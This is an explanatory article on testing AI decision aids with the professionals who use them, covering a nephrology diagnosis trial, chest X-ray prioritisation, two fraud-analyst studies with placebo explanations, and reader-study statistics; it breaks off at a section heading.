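# Testing AI Decision Support with Working Professionals: Application-Grounded User Studies

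## What it means to test an AI decision aid on the people who will use it

An application-grounded user study tests an AI decision aid by having the professionals who would use it do their real task with and without it. A decision aid is software that gives a person a score, warning, explanation or suggestion and leaves the decision to that person. Doctors, fraud analysts and judges work with such software. Researchers compare the decisions made with and without the aid, the time and effort they took and, where possible, what happened to the people affected. The cheaper alternative is technical evaluation, which scores the model without users, often on a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases with known answers).

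A model's accuracy on its own can differ widely from the accuracy of the people who use it. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave difficult written cases of kidney disease to 97 clinicians, three quarters of them kidney specialists. GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI has since replaced, had the right diagnosis among its top three in 77.1% of cases when it worked alone. Clinicians who saw its suggestions reached 57.5%, and clinicians without AI reached 37.2%. The suggestions helped considerably, but using the model's score to predict the assisted clinicians' accuracy would have overestimated it by about 20 percentage points. On 178 occasions, a clinician's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. Clinicians corrected 85 of those answers after reading the suggestion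 and left 93 uncorrected.

### From a model's output to a consequence

Coiera (2019), in *Assessing Technology Success and Failure Using Information Value Chain Theory*, offers a way to find where such losses occur. The chain has five stages: a user interacts with a system, receives information, changes a decision, alters the process of care, and the patient's outcome changes. The number of events usually falls at each stage. In Coiera's example, software reported to cardiac rehabilitation teams on the quality of their care. Of 1,000 indicators in the reports, 614 showed a problem. The teams chose 379 of these for action and dealt with 31, and no outcomes changed. Coiera argues that a better tool would not have helped, because the steep drop came between choosing problems and dealing with them, where the teams may have needed more staff time and leadership.

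Using a decision aid involves several steps. The software shows an output. The professional notices it, understands it, weighs it against other evidence and acts on it, and the action has some effect. A benchmark only compares the output with a stored answer, so it doesn't test any of the steps after the output.

Each step can fail. The output may appear after the doctor has decided, or in a program the doctor seldom opens. A busy user may overlook a warning among dozens of others. A fraud analyst may read a score of 560 out of 1,000 as a 56% chance of fraud when the true chance is much lower. When weighing the advice, a user may reject it when it is right (underreliance), as the kidney specialists did, or follow it when it is wrong (overreliance). Someone who accepts the advice may lack the authority, the time or an available scanner to act on it.

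The last step, from action to effect, failed in a large English trial. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, analysed 93,326 chest X-rays from five hospital trusts. Software read every X-ray, and on randomly chosen days it also flagged the suspicious ones for immediate reporting. Flagging cut the median wait for a report from 47 hours to 34. The median wait for a CT scan, the more detailed scan that may follow, was 53 days with or without flagging. Many of those scans were unrelated to the X-ray, but among scans done within 14 days the median was also the same, at 8 days. Time to a lung cancer diagnosis hardly differed either, at 44 days with flagging and 46 without.

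Woznitza and colleagues think the likely reason is that the hospitals had too little capacity to report X-rays immediately and arrange the next tests. An earlier study by members of the same team supports this explanation. In that study, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients for a CT scan the same day, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. A somewhat more accurate model would probably have made no difference to the later trial.

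The claims a study can support therefore depend on which step it measures. A process measure records how well professionals did the work, and an outcome measure records what happened to the people affected. The number of hours to a report is a process measure, while the stage of the cancer at diagnosis, which did not differ between the arms, is an outcome measure. Time to diagnosis falls between the two, since an earlier diagnosis matters to patients largely because of its effect on treatment and survival. People usually care most about outcomes, but these are often rare and so require large studies. Only 0.6% of the X-rays led to a diagnosis of lung cancer, so Woznitza and colleagues had to plan for 100,000 X-rays to compare about 600 cancers.

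Better outcomes are also the wrong test for some tools. In Coiera's example, a video consultation that saves patients a trip succeeds if their health gets no worse.

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels by who takes part and what they do. The paper is about explanations of a model's output, but the same levels work equally well for scores, warnings and suggestions. Suppose a hospital has software that estimates a patient's risk of pneumonia and lists the findings behind the estimate.

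Doshi-Velez and Kim call the technical evaluation of explanations "functionally grounded evaluation." It involves no human participants. A researcher runs the software on stored records and scores its explanations by a formal proxy for quality, such as how few findings each one lists. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this mainly where earlier studies with people have shown that this type of explanation is useful. They also accept it for immature methods and for cases where an experiment on people would be unethical.

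Human-grounded evaluation involves people but gives them a simplified task. Members of the public might read the list of findings and guess whether the software rated the risk as high, which researchers call forward simulation. They might choose the better of two explanations, or say what change to the record would change the software's answer. Lay participants cost less than doctors and are easier to find, and the method suits general questions, such as which explanations people can follow under severe time pressure. But it doesn't show whether a doctor would diagnose pneumonia any better, and success on such proxy tasks can be misleading.

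Application-grounded evaluation tests a decision aid by having doctors diagnose patients with it. Doctors can do the exact task, using the software on the ward with real patients, or a simpler or partial version, such as reading ten vignettes (written cases that stand in for patients). The simpler version takes less time, so it attracts more volunteers. The kidney trial used a partial version. Its participants were the intended users, but each case gave them curated information around a single diagnosis, whereas real records are fragmentary and noisy. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that, in both versions, researchers should also find out how much an explanation from another person would have helped.

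The border between a partial task and a simplified one is not sharp. Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule that the claim should match the evaluation matters more than which label a study gets. A developer can count words to show that explanations are shorter, but a claim that doctors will catch more pneumonia needs evidence from doctors looking for pneumonia, or at least from people doing something very close to it.

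Most research on explainable AI, meaning methods that show why a model gave its output, is technical and does not test the methods with people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) identified 18,254 papers by keyword and found that only 128, or 0.7%, reported a study with people. A keyword search will have missed some, but hardly enough to change the conclusion. When people do take part, they are seldom the intended users. Of the 22 studies of reliance on AI advice reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), 20 used lay participants or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. About seven simulated the AI's advice instead of using a working system.

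Results from lay participants can be misleading about how professionals will use a decision aid. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a research summary from MIT's Institute for Medical Engineering and Science, describes a study in which non-experts and primary care providers used AI aids to diagnose skin disease. The non-experts became more accurate, largely by deferring to the software, and they trusted a language model's explanations whether these were right or wrong. Incorrect advice did not lead the clinicians into error, and they did best when they saw the prediction with no explanation. A developer who had tested only the non-experts might well have added explanations to a product for clinicians.

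### Four requirements for a convincing study

Recruiting professionals meets only one of the four requirements that Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) set in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*: a real task with a fitting metric, real data, real users and a sound strategy for inference. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2020) had already included the first three and also advised researchers to use proper control groups.

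The task should be one that people will perform where the software will be used, and the metric should reflect the organisation's goal. In fraud review, for example, accuracy alone may not be enough. When an analyst approves a fraudulent order, the shop loses the goods and pays a surcharge to the card processor. Blocking an honest buyer may lose the shop the sale and perhaps the customer too. Accuracy treats these two errors as equal and gives a $10 order the same weight as a $1,000 order. Users' opinions cannot replace a metric that reflects the organisation's goal, because people's confidence in their decisions and their liking for an explanation are poor guides to how well they perform.

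Real data come from the setting where the decision aid will be used. They have gaps and may include thousands of interrelated variables. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* warns that simplified or synthetic data can make an explanation method look better than it is. Real users have the expertise to make sense of the advice or reject it. The aid also has to improve on how well they perform without it, which may be much better than a layperson could.

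A sound strategy for inference requires enough participants and cases, the right comparison arms, and an analysis that accounts for uncertainty. Amarasinghe and colleagues give an example of an otherwise realistic study limited by a missing arm. Lundberg and colleagues asked five anaesthesiologists to spot the risk of low blood oxygen in recorded surgical data, with and without a system that gave both a prediction and an explanation. The doctors did better with the system, but no arm showed them the prediction alone, so the explanations may not have contributed to the improvement. In *Position*, which argues for better user studies, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) examined 607 explainable-AI papers that included a user study and found that most had no baseline or no placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but carries no useful information.

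Studies with real users on real tasks tend to be small because professionals have little time to spare. Chance has a greater effect on the results of a small study.

### Experimental and statistical terms

**Random assignment** means that chance decides who works with the AI. Suppose 40 doctors take part, half of them experienced. Experienced doctors solve 8 cases in 10 and juniors 6, and the software has no effect. If the doctors choose their own group, and 15 experienced doctors and 5 juniors choose the AI, that group will average 7.5 cases and the other group 6.5. The software will appear to help doctors solve one more case in 10. A random draw would put about ten experienced doctors in each group, and both groups would average about 7. Researchers can also randomise larger units, which is called cluster randomisation. Woznitza and colleagues randomised whole days at each site, so all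 X-rays taken there on one day were in the same arm.

In a **parallel design**, each participant works in one arm only. The kidney trial had 44 clinicians without AI and 53 with it. In a **crossover design**, each participant works both with and without the AI. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) describes a crossover study with 16 participants, nine of whom analysed five cases with the AI and then five without, while seven did the reverse. The advantage is that each person serves as their own comparison. If one doctor solves 9 cases with the AI and 7 without, and a weaker colleague solves 6 and 4, a crossover study shows a gain of two cases for both. A parallel study that happened to put the stronger doctor in the arm without AI would compare 7 with 6, and the AI would appear to do harm. Such imbalances tend to even out with many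 participants. The weakness of the crossover design is carry-over. People may learn something in the first half that changes how they work in the second, so about half the participants should start without the AI.

Comparing people with themselves can also mislead. Clinicians in the AI arm of the kidney trial first answered each case unaided, and their accuracy rose from 25.4% before the suggestion to 57.5% after it, a gain of 32 points. The separate group without AI scored 37.2%, so the gain over that group was only 20 points. Perhaps people try less hard on a first answer when they know help is coming, or the two groups may have differed by chance. Either way, the comparison between the randomised groups is the safer estimate.

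A **confidence interval** shows how precisely a study has measured something. If clinicians get 60 of 100 cases right, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. With 600 right out of 1,000, it narrows to between 57% and 63%. The 95% means that if researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. These calculations treat every case as independent. Ten answers from one doctor carry less information than one answer from each of ten doctors, and careful researchers account for this in their analysis.

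When the interval for a difference between two arms includes "no difference", researchers call the result not statistically significant, which is a weaker claim than saying there was no effect. In the X-ray trial, average time to diagnosis with prioritisation was 0.98 times the time without it, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.16, so the data are consistent with anything from a 17% reduction to a 16% increase. The interval for time to a CT scan, from 0.93 to 1.02, was narrow enough to rule out a large benefit.

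An **odds ratio** compares two arms by their odds, the number of successes divided by the number of failures. If 60 of 100 answers are right with AI and 40 of 100 are right without it, the odds are 60/40, or 1.5, and 40/60, or about 0.67. The odds ratio is 1.5 divided by 0.67, or 2.25, although the share of right answers is only 1.5 times as high with AI. Readers often mistake the odds ratio for this second figure. Bentegeac and colleagues report an adjusted odds ratio of 2.8, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 5.2, but assisted clinicians were right only about 1.5 times as often, 57.5% of the time compared with 37.2%.

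The **true positive rate**, or sensitivity, is the share of real cases that a person or a model catches. The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless cases flagged by mistake, and **specificity** is the share correctly left unflagged. If 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, a tool that flags 80 of the ill and 90 of the 900 healthy has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, and more than half of its 170 flags are false. If a researcher instead builds a test set of 500 ill and 500 healthy patients, the tool raises 400 correct flags and 50 false ones at the same two rates, so only one flag in nine is false. The difference comes from the **base rate**, the share of patients who are ill, which has risen from 10% to 50%. A doctor who works with the balanced set may therefore learn to trust the tool's flags more than is warranted on the ward, where fewer patients are ill.

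Low base rates are normal in practice. Woznitza and colleagues had experts review the X-rays on which the software and the radiology report disagreed about a finding. For nodules, small spots that can be an early sign of cancer, the software had a true positive rate of 79% and a false positive rate of 22% within that group. It flagged 1,306 nodules correctly and 5,783 wrongly, so about four flags in five were false. These rates may not hold for all X-rays. The staff who wrote the reports said they could dismiss most false flags quickly, and Woznitza and colleagues expect the extra work to depend on how well users learn the software's strengths and weaknesses.

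## Fraud analysts: two studies of one task that reached different conclusions

The three analysts in these studies review card payments for a large online retailer. Two overlapping research teams tested the same decision aid with them and reached different conclusions. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, found that a fraud score made the analysts faster but less accurate. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the analysts' daily work and found that the score made them faster and more accurate, although it did not measurably reduce the retailer's losses from wrong decisions. Neither team could show that explaining the score improved decisions.

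Both teams included staff of Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. The follow-up study came out as a preprint in 2022 and in the proceedings of AAAI, an AI conference, in 2024.

### The task and the explanations

The retailer's model gives every payment a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. Software approves payments that score below 500 and declines those above 617. The follow-up's data covered 231,362 payments from autumn 2019, of which these two groups made up 82.1% and 3.2%. Payments in between go to an analyst, as do some that the retailer's own rules pick out. The analyst looks at the addresses, the goods, the buyer's device and location, and the card's history, then approves the payment, declines it or escalates it to a senior colleague, who may do more research or contact the customer. Escalation usually produces the right answer but takes much longer.

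The model is a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of questions about features of the payment, such as whether the billing and shipping addresses match. The model uses more than 100 features, and an analyst who sees only the final score can't tell which of them mattered. The researchers tested three methods that estimate how much each feature raised or lowered the score.

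LIME creates thousands of slightly altered copies of the payment, runs the model on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the resulting scores. The weights are the explanation. Because the alterations are random, two runs on the same payment can give somewhat different explanations.

TreeSHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Suppose the average payment scores 300. Knowing only that the addresses don't match raises the expected score to 400, knowing only that the card is new raises it to 500, and knowing both raises it to 700. The address mismatch adds 100 points if it is considered first and 200 if it is considered second, so TreeSHAP assigns it the average, 150. The new card adds 200 or 300, so it gets 250. The two values add up to 400, the difference between this payment's score and the average.

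TreeInterpreter follows the payment down each tree and, at each step, credits the feature tested there with the change in the average score. If a tree tests the address first, the address gets 100 points and the card gets 300. The calculation is simple, but the credit depends on the order of the tests.

Analysts saw the six largest contributions to the model's score in plain language, in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it. All three explanation methods used this format, but they often listed different features. For the same payment, Jesus and colleagues found that TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter had 53.0% of their listed features in common, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%. LIME's explanations were also repetitive, with one feature appearing in 89.7% of them, and the analysts rated LIME below the other two methods for helping them decide faster. All three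 methods describe how the model arrived at its score without adding new evidence about the payment.

### The 2021 study

Jesus and colleagues selected 1,300 past payments from the range that analysts review, choosing them so that half were fraudulent. The analysts first judged 200 payments from the data alone, then 200 with the score as well, and finally 300 with each type of explanation added. They could approve or decline a payment but not escalate it.

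| Information shown | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Good payments blocked | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

The score saved about 15 seconds per payment and lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points. The drop in accuracy had a p-value of 0.08, meaning that a difference at least this large would have an 8% probability if the score had no effect. This is significant at the 0.10 threshold the researchers had set, but not at the more common 0.05. They suggest that the score may have lowered accuracy because every payment in the review range is close to the model's decision threshold, where the model is least certain.

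Accuracy was higher with each type of explanation than with the score alone, and the abstract lists this among the main findings. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described the increase as statistically significant, but it was not significant in the 2021 paper's own tests. Jesus and colleagues had chosen 300 payments per method to detect differences of 15 points, and the gains were between 5 and 9 points.

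An accuracy of 51% is barely better than chance, which is surprising for experienced professionals. The analysts approved more than three quarters of the payments in that arm, although half were fraudulent. The artificially high fraud rate is a likely reason. Only about 15% of the payments they normally review are fraudulent, and they may have judged these payments as if the same rate applied.

Experiments on other tasks support this explanation. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked laboratory professionals to pick out abnormal blood cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. Half the cells were abnormal at first. Professionals who began without feedback on their answers leaned towards "normal" from the start, while novices did not. The professionals did not adjust when the share of abnormal cells fell to 20%. Lyu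 and colleagues think the professionals may have brought the habit from work in which abnormal cells are rare. However, only nine professionals started without feedback.

The base rate seems to affect how readily people report a target more than how well they recognise one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, such as looking for weapons in baggage scans. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. The shift was larger when they learned after each answer whether they had been right. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a field experiment with people who label images, misses similarly fell and false alarms rose as positive cases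 became more common. The same effect is plausible in fraud review but unproven, because analysts read records instead of searching pictures. If it does occur there, a study with an artificial base rate measures professionals while their reporting habits are badly suited to the sample.

### What the follow-up changed

Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the same retailer, model, explanation methods and analysts, but used payments the analysts had not seen before. They left the share of fraud at its actual level of 15% and let the analysts escalate. Each arm had 500 payments. After each decision in every arm, the analysts rated their confidence and the information they had received. Jesus and colleagues had asked such questions only about explanations, so they could not compare the answers with those from the other arms.

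The follow-up also had two placebo arms. In one, the analysts saw the score with an "explanation" that listed randomly chosen features. In the other, the list contained irrelevant features, such as the seconds on the payment's time stamp or the last two digits of an internet address. If analysts do equally well with these lists and with real explanations, the content of the real explanations is probably not helping.

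### Percent Dollar Regret

Amarasinghe and colleagues' largest change was to replace accuracy, which ignores what each error costs, with Percent Dollar Regret as the measure of success. This metric is the revenue lost to the analysts' errors, as a percentage of the revenue that perfect decisions would earn.

The derivation starts with what each decision is worth to the retailer, as a multiple of the payment's value:

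- Approving a good payment brings in the sale, worth 1, and the customer's expected future purchases, worth λ. The total is 1 + λ.
- Declining a fraudulent payment brings in nothing and costs nothing.
- Declining a good payment loses the sale with probability β, since some customers simply pay another way, and loses the customer's future purchases with probability δ. The expected loss is β + δλ.
- Approving a fraudulent payment costs α. This covers the immediate loss and the longer-term risks of attracting more fraud and incurring penalties.

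After analysing the data and consulting the analysts, the researchers set λ at 3, β at 0.5 and δ at 0.1, and gave a missed fraud a cost of 3. A good sale is then worth 4 times its value, and blocking one costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 3, or 0.8 times its value. This gives:

Percent Dollar Regret = (0.8 × value of good payments blocked + 3 × value of frauds approved) ÷ (4 × value of all good payments)

Suppose an analyst reviews 100 payments of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent. Perfect decisions would be worth 85 × $400, or $34,000. An analyst who misses 5 frauds and blocks 10 good payments loses $1,500 on the frauds and $800 on the blocked payments, a regret of 6.8%. One who misses 10 frauds and blocks 5 good payments loses $3,000 and $400, a regret of 10%. Both analysts are 85% accurate. Someone who approves every payment is also 85% accurate but has a regret of 13.2%. At these costs, blocking a payment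 is worthwhile when the chance of fraud is above about 21%.

Both the preprint and the published paper give α as −3, which doesn't fit their formula. The formula adds up losses, so a negative α would make regret fall with every fraud the analysts missed. The minus sign makes sense if α stands for the revenue from a missed fraud, because subtracting revenue of −3 from the possible revenue produces a loss of 3. The results also fit a positive α. With equal-sized payments and the error rates of the analysts who saw only the score, the formula gives a regret of about 9% if α is 3 and about −4% if α is −3. The paper reports 8.9%.

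The researchers also assumed that each escalated payment was decided correctly, and they added 600 seconds to its time. An analyst who escalated everything would have zero regret but would take more than ten minutes per payment, so regret is only meaningful alongside time.

### Results with the realistic design

| Information shown | Regret | Mean time | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Good payments blocked | Escalated |
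|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
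| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% |

Analysts' accuracy rose from 76.6% to 82.2% with the score (p = 0.03), but regret did not change significantly. Almost all of the accuracy gain came from blocking fewer good payments, which is the cheaper error, and the share of frauds caught hardly changed. Accuracy is a poor measure here because approving every payment would have been about 85% accurate, which is higher than the analysts' accuracy in any arm.

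The score also cut the mean time from 79.2 to 51.3 seconds, mostly because analysts escalated fewer payments. Each escalation added 600 seconds, so the fall in escalations from 5.9% to 2.2% of payments accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. Without the added time, the means are roughly 44 and 38 seconds, so the analysts' own work became only about 6 seconds faster. Fewer escalations benefit the retailer, but the size of the benefit depends on the assumption that each one takes a senior colleague ten minutes.

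The analysts took 16 seconds longer with TreeSHAP explanations than with the score alone (p = 0.01), and 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03). The 6 extra seconds with LIME were not significant. Excluding time added for escalations, the slowdown with TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter was about 10 seconds, which the analysts probably spent reading. Amarasinghe and colleagues found no significant improvement in regret, accuracy or the number of escalations to offset the slowdown.

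The estimates of regret are imprecise, however. Each arm contained only about 75 frauds, and because regret counts dollars, one expensive order can noticeably change it. In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, which tried simulated users on the same task, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) calculated 90% confidence intervals for the analysts' regret of 6.8% to 11.2% with the score alone and 7.8% to 11.6% with TreeSHAP. A benefit or harm of a percentage point or two could easily have gone undetected, and that might be a lot of money for a large retailer.

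Martin and colleagues also calculated what the regret would have been if the model had decided alone. It ranged from 10.2% on the payments in the TreeInterpreter arm to 16.4% on those in the LIME arm. The model was the same in both arms, so the difference must come from the payments. LIME's poor result of 11.6% may therefore be due only to the analysts in that arm getting harder or more expensive cases by chance.

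### Confidence without better decisions

The decision aid looked much better in the analysts' ratings. They said they were sure of their decision on 12% of payments with the data alone and on 24% with the score. Real explanations raised this share by more than 10 further points (p < 0.001). The analysts also felt better informed, giving the available information one of the top two ratings on 43% of payments with the data alone and 54% with the score. Explanations added roughly another 10 points.

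With the placebo explanations, regret was 9.0% for random features and 9.7% for irrelevant ones, similar to regret with the real explanations. Irrelevant features also slowed the analysts about as much as real ones did. But the analysts were about as confident with the placebos as with the score alone, and they rated the information as much worse, even though they had the same payment data and the same score. The content of the real explanations therefore affected how the analysts felt about their decisions but had no detectable effect on the decisions themselves.

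*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that the common comparison of an explanation with no explanation is a flawed test, because almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will make users more satisfied. But an uninformative, or placebo, explanation can also make users perform worse. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), participants tried to predict how an image classifier would respond, and those who had trained with uninformative explanations did worse than those who had trained with none. An explanation that beats a placebo may therefore still be no better than no explanation, so a study should include both comparisons, as the fraud study did.

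*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used two older language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in place of human readers to judge forecasts of a household's electricity use, with and without written explanations. The explanations raised the models' confidence whether or not their content was meaningful, and did not improve accuracy. The fraud analysts became more confident only when the explanations were real, a difference that a study using language models in their place would have missed.

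### Three analysts and a fixed order

Amarasinghe and colleagues had only three analysts, so they could not assign different people to different arms and randomised the payments instead. All three analysts worked through the arms in the same order: data only, then the score, then the explanations, starting with TreeSHAP and ending with the placebos. The 2021 study had also moved from data to score to explanations, so that the analysts could get used to the new information gradually.

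Because the conditions came in a fixed order, earlier ones may have affected the results of later ones. The analysts always saw the score after working without it, so some of the gain in speed may come from practice with the experiment. Practice cannot explain why they then slowed down when explanations appeared, but tiredness or an unfamiliar display could. The analysts were slower with TreeSHAP than with the random features (p = 0.08) and escalated more often (p = 0.03). Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that by the end the analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations.

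The analysts' decisions may also have drifted during the experiment. They approved 71.7% of payments in the first arm, 80.8% with the score, 83.1% with TreeSHAP and nearly 86% with the placebos. Over the same sequence, the share of frauds they caught fell from 48.6% to 38.7% with random features and 29.9% with irrelevant ones. The explanations may have reassured the analysts, or the analysts may have become more willing to approve payments as the experiment went on. The design cannot separate these possibilities. The rise in confidence is easier to interpret, because a steady effect of practice would not have made confidence fall again in the placebo arms at the end.

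Amarasinghe and colleagues checked their timing results with a regression model that accounted for differences between analysts and between payments of different value. The estimates barely changed. The model addresses the possibility that one unusually slow analyst distorted the averages, but it does not account for the order of the arms.

Rotating the order of the arms across analysts, or mixing payments from several arms in each session, would have helped. Researchers can also try to limit carry-over through instructions when the same participants must use several tools. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 clinicians judged chest X-rays with different types of explanation, and the researchers repeatedly told them that each type came with a different AI model, so that their opinion of one would not affect how they used the next.

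The three analysts were the only ones available for this retailer's payments. The results therefore describe the team that would use the explanations, but it is unclear whether these findings apply to other teams.

### Why the conclusions differ

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different conclusions to their more realistic design, but the two studies disagree less about explanations than this suggests. Neither found that explanations significantly improved decisions over the score alone. The studies mainly conflict on the effect of the score, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in 2021 and raised it by nearly 6 in the follow-up.

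The base rate and the metric do not fully explain this conflict. If the analysts in the 2021 study had made errors at the same rates on a sample with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been 77% with the data alone, 72% with the score, and between 78% and 80% with the explanations. If all payments were also the same size, regret would have been 11.6% with the data alone, 13.8% with the score, and between 11.5% and 12.4% with the explanations. At this base rate, the explanations do about as well as the data alone, or slightly better, so the base rate does affect their ranking. But the score still comes last on both measures.

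Something else must have changed its effect. In the follow-up, analysts could pass on cases they were unsure about. They had also taken part in an earlier experiment with the score and may have learned how much weight to give it. Chance could also explain the difference, given a p-value of 0.08 and only 200 payments in each of the two arms that Jesus and colleagues compared. Because the follow-up changed several things at once, it cannot show which of them mattered. But it is better evidence about the retailer's situation, since the analysts had their usual options and saw fraud about as often as they normally do.

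### What the analysts wanted

In interviews after the follow-up, the analysts mainly asked for more context on the highlighted features and for explanations that changed the screen itself to direct them to the relevant information. They wanted the context, such as how the features related to past decisions, so that they could build trust over time. Changing the screen would save them time, whereas the separate list of six features gave them more to read. They also pointed out that in their normal work they learn from feedback on their decisions, which the experiment did not provide.

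Martin and colleagues later asked the analysts to rate, from 0 to 4, how much each feature mattered for various reasons to suspect or clear a payment. The features in the explanations averaged a little over 2 for reasons to suspect fraud and about 1.2 for reasons to clear a payment. According to the analysts, all features matter about equally when a payment is legitimate. This may partly explain why the lists saved no time. A single odd detail can make a payment suspicious, but clearing a payment means checking that nothing is wrong, and about 85% of the payments the analysts review are legitimate.

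Analysts in other fields also check AI output themselves. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) describes crime analysts who use AI to find offences that the same person may have committed. The analysts frequently compared its suggestions with results from their traditional methods, and the researchers recommend building those methods into the software.

Newer fraud tools come closer to what the analysts asked for. The system in *FAA Framework* (2025) uses a language model to investigate card payments on which the detection model is uncertain and to write a report on the evidence. Its developers assessed how well it classified payments and how good the evidence was. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) presents a similar system, tested without analysts. The paper says a study with fraud analysts is still needed to find out whether the reports make reviews better or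 shorter.

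## Radiologists: from re-reading stored images to live screening

In a **reader study**, several radiologists (the readers) judge the same set of stored images twice, once with AI and once without, and researchers compare their answers with a reference diagnosis. Using the same images in both conditions avoids a problem in the fraud study, where analysts saw each payment only once and an arm could look worse simply because it contained harder payments. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes the reader study as the design that the US Food and Drug Administration requires when it evaluates imaging tests before sale.

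In a typical protocol, registered with the clinical study registry ISRCTN, 18 clinicians look for fractures in 500 X-rays without help. Four weeks later, they judge the same X-rays with a commercial AI tool. The two rounds produce 18,000 readings in total. Two senior radiologists independently decide which X-rays show a fracture.

The four weeks are the **washout**, a pause that lets the readers forget the images. Someone who remembers an unusual fracture may do better the second time whether or not the AI helps. Researchers often wait at least a month, but some wait much less. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, the gap ranged from 0 to 18 days and averaged about six, and the session without AI always came first. Even a long washout addresses only memory of particular images, so researchers should still vary which condition comes first.

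### Why more images cannot replace readers

Readers differ in skill and images differ in difficulty. A model with random effects treats both as samples from larger populations, so that the conclusions can extend to other radiologists and other patients. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, set out the usual version:

θᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

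Here θᵢⱼ is the measured performance of reader j in condition i, either "with AI" or "without AI". Researchers often measure performance by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a reader rates a random image with the disease as more suspicious than a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The overall mean is μ, and τᵢ is the average effect of the condition, which the researchers want to estimate. Rⱼ is the reader's general skill. The term (τR)ᵢⱼ is the reader's individual response to the condition, since AI may help one radiologist and distract another. The error εᵢⱼ comes from the particular images and the reader's inconsistency.

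General skill cancels out when the same people work in both conditions. With r readers, the variance of the average difference between the conditions is then:

(2/r) × [σ²(τR) + σ²(ε) − Cov₁ + (r − 1)(Cov₂ − Cov₃)]

The first term in the brackets is the variance of the personal responses, and the second is the variance of the errors. The errors covary because all readers judge the same images, so a hard set lowers all their scores together. Cov₁ is the covariance between one reader's errors in the two conditions, Cov₂ between two readers' errors in the same condition, and Cov₃ between two readers' errors in different conditions. Adding images shrinks every term except σ²(τR), so only adding readers can average out the personal responses.

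Suppose AI raises the AUC by 0.05 on average, but its true effect varies between radiologists with a standard deviation of 0.02. With three readers, even unlimited images leave the average with a standard error of 0.02/√3, or about 0.012. Three readers also give a poor estimate of how much readers vary, so the difference must be at least 4.3 standard errors, or about 0.050, to be significant. The study would detect the effect only about 60% of the time. With eight readers, the standard error is 0.007 and the threshold falls to 2.4 standard errors, or about 0.017.

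Hillis and Schartz ran the calculation on data from five radiologists who had read MRI scans of the aorta in two formats. The middle column shows how many patients' scans a new study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05. The last column continues the example above.

| Readers | Patients needed | Significant difference with unlimited images |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | More than 2,000 | 0.050 |
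| 5 | 213 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 170 | 0.021 |
| 8 | 134 | 0.017 |

A study with five readers would need only 126 patients if its conclusions applied only to those five. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for any claim about radiologists in general. If a study has fewer, they advise limiting the claim to the readers who took part.

### AI predictions and clinical history, tested separately

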